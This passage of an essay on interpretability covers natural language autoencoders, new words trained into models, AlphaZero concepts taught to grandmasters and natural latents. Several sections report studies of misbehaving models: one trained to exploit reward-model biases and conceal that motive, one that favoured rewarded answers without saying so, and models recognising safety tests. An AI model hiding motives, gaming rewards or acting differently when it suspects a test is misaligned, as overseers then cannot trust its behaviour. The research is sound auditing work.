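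It also doesn't deal with the feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms. The phrases for what the feature responds to and what it promotes can both be accurate and save bits without explaining why one leads to the other. More tests of the same kind would only make us surer of the two phrases. Explaining the link, if there is one, would require tracing the steps between the two inside the network.

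## Text as the compressed form of a network's state

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one activation at a time, whereas a label describes one feature across many inputs. The NLA turns the activation into a few short passages of English, then reconstructs an approximation of it from those passages alone. This is the most direct experiment so far on whether explanations in words are compression, because the code is English and researchers can measure how much of the network's state can be recovered from it.

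### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation at one position in the prompt, where the model would normally take in the numbers for a word. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages.

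The other copy, the reconstructor, reads these passages without access to the activation or the text it came from. It has only the layers up to the one under study. A final step, which it learns in training, turns its own activation at the end of the passages into a guess at the original. Training reduces the average squared error of this guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\rVert^2$$

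Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess from $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and texts. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is $1 - \mathcal{L}/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error of always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always guessing the average. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so the score depends only on the activation's direction.

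The reconstructor learns from its errors through the usual small adjustments to its parameters. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it picks whole words at random according to its own probabilities, and a word can't change by a small amount. It uses reinforcement learning instead, which makes a text more probable if the reconstructor reconstructed the network's state well from it.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a "warm start". They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Then they trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce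 the activation from the summary.

After the warm start, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 had access only to the text, not the activation, so any careful reader of the text could have written down a good part of what the reconstructor recovers. Joint training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How many bits the text has to carry

The rate-distortion formula for Gaussian numbers gives a rough idea of how much information the text has to convey. If an activation varies equally along 400 independent directions and hardly at all along any others, an FVE of 0.75 takes one bit per direction, or 400 bits in total.

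| FVE | Bits for 400 effective dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (typical after the warm start) | 124 |
| 0.60 | 264 |
| 0.75 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 464 |

A paragraph of English can hold this much information. At 100 words, it has about 600 characters, or 1,440 bits at Shannon's early figure of 2.4 bits per character and 600 bits if the true figure is one. The texts in these NLAs can run to almost 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, so they could hold between 2,000 and 4,800 bits. On these assumptions, the longest texts are 5 to 12 times as long as an ideal code.

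Many of the extra bits are probably of no use to the reconstructor. The verbalizer can write many different texts for one activation, and specifying the wording of any one of them takes bits. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. The original training also limits the texts' length but doesn't reward brevity. In NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on length made the texts 28% shorter without lowering the FVE, and a larger penalty made them about 40% shorter but lowered the FVE by 0.015.

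The 400-bit figure depends heavily on the assumption that all 400 directions are equally important. If 40 of them held 90% of the variance, an ideal code would encode only those 40, and an FVE of 0.75 would take about 52 bits. If 4,096 directions were equally important, the same FVE would take 4,096 bits, which is more than most of the texts could hold. The formula also assumes that the sender encodes many activations together, whereas an NLA writes a separate text for each one.

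The FVE also does not reflect which bits a reader cares about. Whether a model treats its situation as a test is a single bit, and the direction that carries it might account for a tiny share of the variance, so a text could omit it with almost no loss in FVE. By contrast, *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that the last passage of a text matters most for reconstruction because it describes the final token, which anyone with the transcript already knows.

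The calculation also leaves out the codebook. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are each a full-scale language model or a large part of one, and both start with the original model's knowledge of English and its way of representing things. The FVE measures what the reconstructor can recover from the text. A human reader, who knows English but doesn't have the reconstructor, may recover much less.

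### Why the text is readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Any string of tokens works if the reconstructor can decode it. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

The text stays readable because training starts from readable summaries and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to them. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the warm start. Leaving out some details, the verbalizer minimises the average of

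$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\rVert^2 + \beta \log_2 \frac{V(z \mid \mathbf{h})}{V_0(z \mid \mathbf{h})}$$

where $V$ is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to the text, $V_0$ is the probability it gave after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the logarithm is the number of bits that somebody would waste by encoding the new verbalizer's texts with a code designed for the old one. So the penalty discourages changes in how the verbalizer writes, whatever the length of the text.

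An NLA is therefore a fairly accurate code, but it is in English because the researchers required it, not because English compresses well. The experiment then measured how much information English can carry. The result supports the saving claim, at least for a receiver as well equipped as the reconstructor, but it doesn't support the idea that a good enough code will become an explanation without further help.

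Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. If a consistent rule changed the wording of every text and the reconstructor first reversed the change, every reconstruction score would stay the same, although a person would read different claims. The tests with paraphrases and French translations suggest that nothing so extreme has happened in the Claude NLAs, since a private code built on particular words would stop working after translation.

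Researchers produced a less extreme case by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changing only the summaries for the warm start. One NLA started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. After joint training, the FVE was 0.70 for the first NLA and 0.68 for the second. Another Claude model then checked claims from both against the original inputs, and its ratings averaged 7.6% accuracy for the first NLA and 0.7% for the second. Before joint training, these averages were 21% and 0.08%.

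The false summaries usually still quoted the last words of the input correctly, which may account for much of the second NLA's score. In a companion test, the researchers ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Within 100 steps of joint training, the statement had disappeared from the verbalizer's texts.

Both results make sense if the text is only a code. Training removes a sentence that never changes because it takes up space without carrying any information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the input carries information, so training puts little pressure on the NLA to correct it. These NLAs were small, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. But its FVE is lower than that of the NLAs for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, even though it did best on four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five tests of how informative the texts were.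 They warn that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Even the Claude NLAs often get details wrong. Given an input about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the input did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were related to the input. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout joint training, while the FVE rose.

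Šekrst and Geld explain this by dividing a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises it. In their example, a text says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps the reconstructor identify the activation. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, we could delete it, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If it does add something, the score depends on how the words change the reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Similarly, Donnellan's hearer can identify the man described as drinking a martini even though the man's glass contains water.

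Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that a claim's truth affects reconstruction. They deleted single claims from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the input worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences were noisy, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any one claim.

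Šekrst and Geld answer that closeness alone would produce the same order, because true claims about a text are on average the closest to it and unrelated claims the furthest away. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the test covered no claims about what the model was doing with the input. They also argue that the rate of false claims should have fallen if training penalised falsehood. These answers are convincing, though they do not rule out a small direct effect of truth.

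*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for another open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gives clearer evidence that a close reconstruction doesn't require a true text. It reports that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in this NLA's texts had no support in the input. Yet replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style and keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name can still be informative, since "James" in the text may indicate to the reconstructor that a man's first name belongs there, even if the input mentions Mike.

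The same post describes an attempt to make the texts more truthful by adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the input. Over 800 steps of training, the share of names and numbers found in the input rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE hardly changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The later texts were more than three times as accurate by this measure but only slightly better as codes. This is a single experiment with a low FVE, and the reward checks only for exact matches, so the verbalizer could earn it by copying names from the input.

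A compressionist can reply that the loss measured the wrong error, and that true texts will score best once factual mistakes count as distortion. The experiment supports this reply, but somebody had to decide that names should be right and check them against a record. Claims about the input can be checked against the input itself, but there is no such record for checking a claim that the model is softening bad news.

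### Editing the text to change the model

An NLA makes it easy to test such a claim by intervention, because researchers can edit the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

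$$\Delta = \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z_{\text{mouse}}) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

They then added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the real activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the guess from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

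This experiment has a weakness, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, because adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" in almost any context. In another experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to one activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. The edit did not specify a number, so the model had to use the new information. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

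Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits reveal a causal connection, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The model might respond to the added direction as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. The edit also tests only whether the reconstructor can turn the word "penalty" into a direction that the model treats as a penalty, not whether the verbalizer was right about the state before the edit. Researchers could check this by making the same edit to a text known to be wrong. If the model's behaviour changed just as much, the success of the edit would be no evidence for the original text.

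### Whether the model represents a test

Claims about beliefs matter most in safety testing, where a model may behave better if it recognises the test. The NLA for Opus 4.6 often produced texts about being tested when the model's own output expressed no such suspicion. Anthropic reports such texts for 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding and 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

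Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. Across eleven tests, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the NLA's measure of the belief or left it the same. Pushing the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The measure missed some cases. In one test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned its suspicions, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

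Šekrst and Geld object that a state that represents artificial-looking prompts, or the format of exam questions, would change in the same way under all these conditions. This is a good objection to the rewritten prompts, since rewriting also changes the format, but it is weaker against the direct changes to the activations. The researchers derived those changes from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain the result. The state might still represent the topic of testing rather than a belief. A prompt that looks artificial but is clearly not a test would help to separate these possibilities.

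Another experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, so the researchers knew the right answer. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about a fictitious study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

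In the successful attempts, the NLA's texts typically described the chocolate and similar oddities as known reward-model biases. These are true claims about why the model acts as it does, so an NLA can produce correct explanations as well as identify states. But the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so the claims may have come partly from its own parameters rather than from the activation. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation contributed too. A true claim is useful to an auditor whichever source it came from, but it explains the activation only if it came from the activation.

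Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't establish that NLAs are right, though they don't deny that NLAs can be. The strongest evidence for the texts comes from other tests. Šekrst and Geld go too far in saying that such tests are unavailable for hidden goals and deception, because claims about these often imply something about behaviour that researchers can check. They themselves suggest an easy method: edit the claim, see whether the reconstruction changes, and use the difference to alter the model. This method has the same weakness as the rabbit experiment, but it would at least identify claims that make no difference.

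### Whether the verbalizer only rewrites the input

Another objection is that the verbalizer may ignore most of the activation and guess at the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to all methods that describe activations in words. The paper reports a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Existing NLAs for the original models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word never appears in the models' output, although a clever reader might guess it from the hints.

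In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) rule out hints from the text. They fed the same neutral text to an original model and to a version altered to have a secret word, subtracted one model's activation from the other's, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. At positions before the user's message, the text is identical for both models and unrelated to the secret, so any information about the secret must come from the activations. For most of the altered models, the verbalizer still produced the secret word at some of these positions. It also produced some false alarms, writing "book" for nearly all the altered models, including those with a different secret.

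Training on such differences helped further. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of texts containing the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven altered models held out of training. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer can describe combinations that are new to it. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across about 30,000 combinations and four open models, 80% to 87% of the texts at the best position contained the expected word, here "queen". The subtracted word almost never appeared. To check that the third word, here "woman", was not enough to produce the expected word, they looked only at analogies where its activation alone never did. The combined activation still produced the expected word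 in 77% to 82% of the texts.

The verbalizer's words follow the arithmetic of the activations, so the text uses some of the structure of what it encodes. This is evidence against treating the text as an arbitrary name for an activation, like an entry number in a dictionary, because adding two entry numbers gives the number of an unrelated entry. A compressionist would expect the text to use this structure, since a code that exploits structure is usually shorter. But a description can follow the structure and still be wrong about what the activation does.

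The shared codebook also limits where an NLA works. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the original NLAs on lightly retrained models, the FVE usually changed little, but it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Llama-3.3-70B on prompts about the secret word. The NLA became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had retrained on trillions of tokens, mostly code.

### When a shorter text helps more than the full one

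Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA texts can help a reader more than the original input does. They used documents whose authors' age group, historical period or native language was known. Qwen3-8B guessed these properties either from the document itself or from NLA texts for four to eight randomly chosen activations that it had computed while processing the document. It guessed better from the NLA texts for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question that the researchers tried.

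Qwen3-8B guessed these properties of the author better from the NLA texts than from the documents, even though the model computes its activations from the document and the NLA texts lose some of that information. The likely reason is that Qwen3-8B works out these properties while predicting the next word, but can't readily report them when asked. The NLA text puts them in a form it can use. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, guessed far better from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B did, so it had less to gain.

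The total number of bits does not explain this benefit. For Qwen3-8B, a text with less information was the better explanation because it included results that the reader would otherwise have had to compute, much as the account of the three stars saved its reader from running a simulation.

Better reconstruction did not always make the texts more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing followed their NLAs through 500 steps of joint training, and all the scores they tracked improved during the first 100. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, and recovery of secret words improved for most of the training. But the texts became less useful for identifying a book's historical period, and they mentioned plausible methods less often when the model had solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced useful information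 with information that helped the reconstructor more.

They tried to reduce false claims with a separate reward for accuracy. When they applied it throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims easily avoid error, just as "some land heads and some land tails" is true of nearly any record of coin flips. Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better. The texts became substantially more accurate, and among the other scores, only the one for detecting artificially added concepts clearly fell.

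They also tested whether the NLA's text could reveal why a model gave its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one more with a wrong option marked. If the model answered that last question wrongly, they asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine this from the NLA's text alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the training method helped. Bazzani and Mossing think that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. In that case, even a text from which the activation could be perfectly reconstructed would not explain the answer.

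## Concepts a network has and human languages lack

An NLA can describe an activation only in existing English words, but a network may rely on a pattern that nobody has named. If words are codes, a definition can supply the missing word. If words are a different kind of representation, a machine might be able to use a new label that still gives people no idea what it means.

A compressionist can accept that a network might have concepts that human languages lack, so the disagreement is about whether people can always learn them. Researchers have studied this by giving language models new words and by teaching people unnamed concepts.

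### New words for language models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models divide up the world differently, and that researchers need new words for the differences. One of their examples is a neuron that OpenAI named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly matched how positive a text was. The neuron probably doesn't respond to exactly what people mean by sentiment, but its name makes it easy to assume that it does. A new word would help researchers avoid that assumption.

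They accept that existing words could describe any concept at enough length, but compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house", which is the codebook argument. They also say that one can refer to a concept without understanding it, which the rival view would predict.

Their method adds one word to a model's vocabulary. The researchers write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each prompt with one response that has the intended property and one that does not. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, until the model favours the response with the property. All other parameters stay fixed, so the model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

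In one experiment, researchers asked Google's Gemma model to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The guesses varied much more when the prompt included a new word trained to mean "different from before". Another new word helped Gemma keep to a requested length, which it never did on the test prompts with the ordinary word "ensure".

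Both of these words teach a human concept to a model. To get a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. Gemma then gave its responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most of its responses a 4. But the new word combined sensibly with "extremely" and "not". A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good produced a refusal, and refusals were often the responses that Gemma scored lowest. A person can learn this only by reading the responses, because the word itself is a list of numbers.

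Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven properties, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked a small Gemma model about each word. A stronger model summarised Gemma's answers as an instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction, or with a synonym Gemma had suggested, and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour remained. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

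| Property | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can score well here even if a person couldn't learn the word's meaning from it. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it lists a confused or unhelpful tone, random words or characters, and spelling mistakes, not wrong answers. A reader would probably not guess that the new word just meant "incorrect".

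In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned to associate with one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The example shows that a label can work across models without having a relevant meaning for people. It is weak evidence that people can't learn the concept, though, because anyone can now learn that "lack" means "short" to these models.

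Other synonyms may reveal little about what the model learned. The word that produced frequent use of "like" began training from the embedding of "single", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it ("solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single") look like traces of that starting point.

The closest case to a concept that people lack is a word for responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference response. With this word in the prompt, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. We can define the concept in one sentence, but most people couldn't use the definition to recognise a case without running Gemini. In terms of conditional complexity, the concept is simple given English and Gemini, but probably very complex given English alone. A short definition is therefore not enough if it depends on something the reader can't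 use.

Models can also lack words that people have. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average. None of the experiments with trained words tested whether a person could learn a new word's meaning.

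### Teaching chess to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

To choose a move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it chose and several that it rejected, and looked for a direction in its activations that was always at least as strong in the chosen one. For each concept, they solved

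$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ steps of the chosen and rejected continuations. Some concepts lead AlphaZero to avoid something, and for these the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{v}$ favours directions with few non-zero entries, so the search itself prefers short descriptions.

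This produced many candidates, and the researchers kept only those that seemed both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

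The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally tried the same number of new puzzles for those concepts. All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The largest individual gain was from 0% to 42%. The smallest was from 38% to 44%, a difference of one puzzle.

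The new puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made that comparison with the network. The players may have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to prefer rather than the particular concepts. But the scores may also understate what they learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned its move in their notes before choosing another. For one concept, a player found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different one afterwards.

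The results support the claim that experts, at least, can learn some concepts that nobody has named. They do not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for teachability. The 97.6% figure is also not an estimate of the share that people could not understand, since many of the original candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

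The lessons contained no verbal definitions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) states that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. It describes one as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and another as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. Any grandmaster understands the second description, but the one who studied that concept missed all four of its puzzles before the lesson and solved two of the four afterwards. Nobody tested whether the description alone would have helped. It probably would not have helped much, because it fits many ordinary plans and so hardly narrows down the next move.

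A compressionist can compare the lesson to a prequential code, in which the receiver learns a pattern from examples without anyone stating it. The comparison is good, but it means that most of what the grandmasters learned did not come from words. They may now be able to use a pattern that neither they nor the researchers can state.

When people can acquire a missing concept, they do not always do so through words. For some concepts, though, a definition works better than examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a computer program had learned.

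### Whether people could understand everything important

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model depends on it but nobody can translate it into human terms. They think interpretability depends on a conjecture they propose, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system within some "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may take as much time as they need and use good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

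Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are not arguing that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. Until someone does, no example could refute the strong form, because a defender could always say that an incomprehensible system belongs to a different class.

Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so by analogy, perhaps some minds can explain any other mind of the same class. But simulation is much easier than explanation. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in Llama-3-8B without understanding the model. The analogy supports the claim that people can follow any computation step by step, but understanding also requires a description short enough for a person to reason with.

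The weak form is more plausible but may not be enough for safety work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the variance explained. A description can explain much of the variance, as with NLAs, and still omit something important for safety.

### When one agent's concepts determine another's

There is also a theorem about translation between concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each of them explains the connection between the observations by a variable that nobody observes directly, called a latent. Alice's is $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda_B$. The theorem has three conditions:

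1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
2. Each latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once we know the latent, learning $X_1$ does not help us to predict $X_2$.
3. Either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's latent.

If these conditions hold, Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever latent he uses:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) = 0$$

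Here $H$ is the average number of bits that someone who knows Bob's latent would still need to identify Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like Alice's "natural".

Temperature is an approximate example. When the gas in a container has settled down, we can measure its temperature quite precisely from either of two well-separated portions. Once we know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one portion barely helps us predict how they move in the other. Noun gender may be another example. In the French sentence *la table est mise*, the article and the participle's ending each show that the noun is feminine, and once we know the gender, neither helps us predict the other. This would fit Brinkmann and colleagues' finding of a single gender entry shared by many languages.

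Bob's latent must contain everything the two observations have in common, because it accounts for their whole connection. Each observation determines Alice's latent, so her latent is one of the things they have in common. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee a translation, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so each of them must determine hers.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether most flips in the other were heads. The coin's bias therefore determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits.

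A natural latent contains only the information needed to connect the observations, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often represent it. This is the best reason to expect people and networks that compress the same world to arrive at some of the same concepts. Natural latents may also be the concepts we could name most easily, although Wentworth and Lorell say that someone still has to work out which word goes with which latent.

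The theorem helps least with concepts that people lack. Its first condition is that both agents make the same predictions, but AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters partly because it evaluates some continuations differently. The agents need to agree about only two observations, so the theorem can still cover ideas where AlphaZero's predictions match those of human players, but it guarantees nothing about the ideas that make their predictions differ. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent.

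Even when all the conditions hold, the translation may be useless to a person. Bob could use the position and velocity of every molecule in one portion of the gas as his latent. These determine the temperature, but Bob might never have thought of temperature, and he would need an enormous calculation to find it. The theorem limits how much uncertainty remains after translation, but not how long the translation is or how much work it takes.

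### Definitions too long to hold in mind

The main reason to doubt that people can always learn a concept their language lacks is that its definition may be too long. By Shannon's early estimate of the information in English, a million-bit definition would take about 70,000 words, the length of a short book. People learn concepts of this size, usually by learning simpler terms first and using them to define harder ones. A billion-bit definition would take 70 million words. Reading it would take about a year and a half at eight hours a day, and the reader could not keep it in mind while deciding whether a new case fitted.

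A machine could learn a billion-bit codebook entry, which is too long for any person to learn. If the concept saves 100 bits each time the machine uses it, the entry will have saved as many bits as it contains after ten million uses. It would also fill less than 1% of the parameters of Llama-3-8B. Nobody knows whether networks have concepts like this, but the codebook argument gives no reason to think they don't.

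The shortest description of a network may also use a vocabulary that is alien to us. As with "green" and "grue", length does not settle which words should be basic, and a description that starts from English can add new terms wherever they make it shorter overall. These terms need definitions in English, which favors concepts that are simple in our own terms and limits how far the vocabulary can move from ours. But a short definition can still be unclear, as very terse computer programs often are. If a pattern has no short definition in English, the method must either include a long one or treat the pattern as noise.

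*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several senses in which people call AI alien. In one sense, an alien idea is one that human scientists would be unlikely to think of but could express and evaluate once someone had stated it. AlphaZero's plans are probably of this kind, since the grandmasters called some clever and others unnatural, and could follow them after seeing the moves. A concept with a billion-bit definition would be alien in a much stronger sense. The chess study can't show whether AlphaZero has any such concepts, because the researchers discarded candidates that another network could not learn from examples.

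### What to do with a part that has no name

A researcher may find a direction in a model's activations that clearly affects its behaviour but that nobody can label. If she expects short mathematical descriptions to be easy to put into words, she will take the missing label as a sign that her method has divided the network badly, and look for a shorter description. This is often sensible, because sparse autoencoders give many parts that are easier to label than neurons, and a computer can measure the length of thousands of descriptions without anyone reading them.

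But this approach cannot identify a part that is correct but has no name. Automatic labelling makes this worse, because a language model required to write a label will usually choose an existing word that roughly fits, as researchers did with the sentiment neuron. The parsimony criterion does not help either, unless someone has already checked that the shorter mathematics is at least as easy to interpret.

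If she treats wording as a separate task, she has to choose a reader and test what the words enable that reader to do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a direct test in which a person studies a machine's concept and then predicts whether it applies to new examples. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures the benefit of an explanation as

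$$E = \tau_{\text{explained}} - \tau_{\text{unaided}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{explained}}$ is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation and $\tau_{\text{unaided}}$ is the average score of people who studied only examples. It found that explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to learn from.

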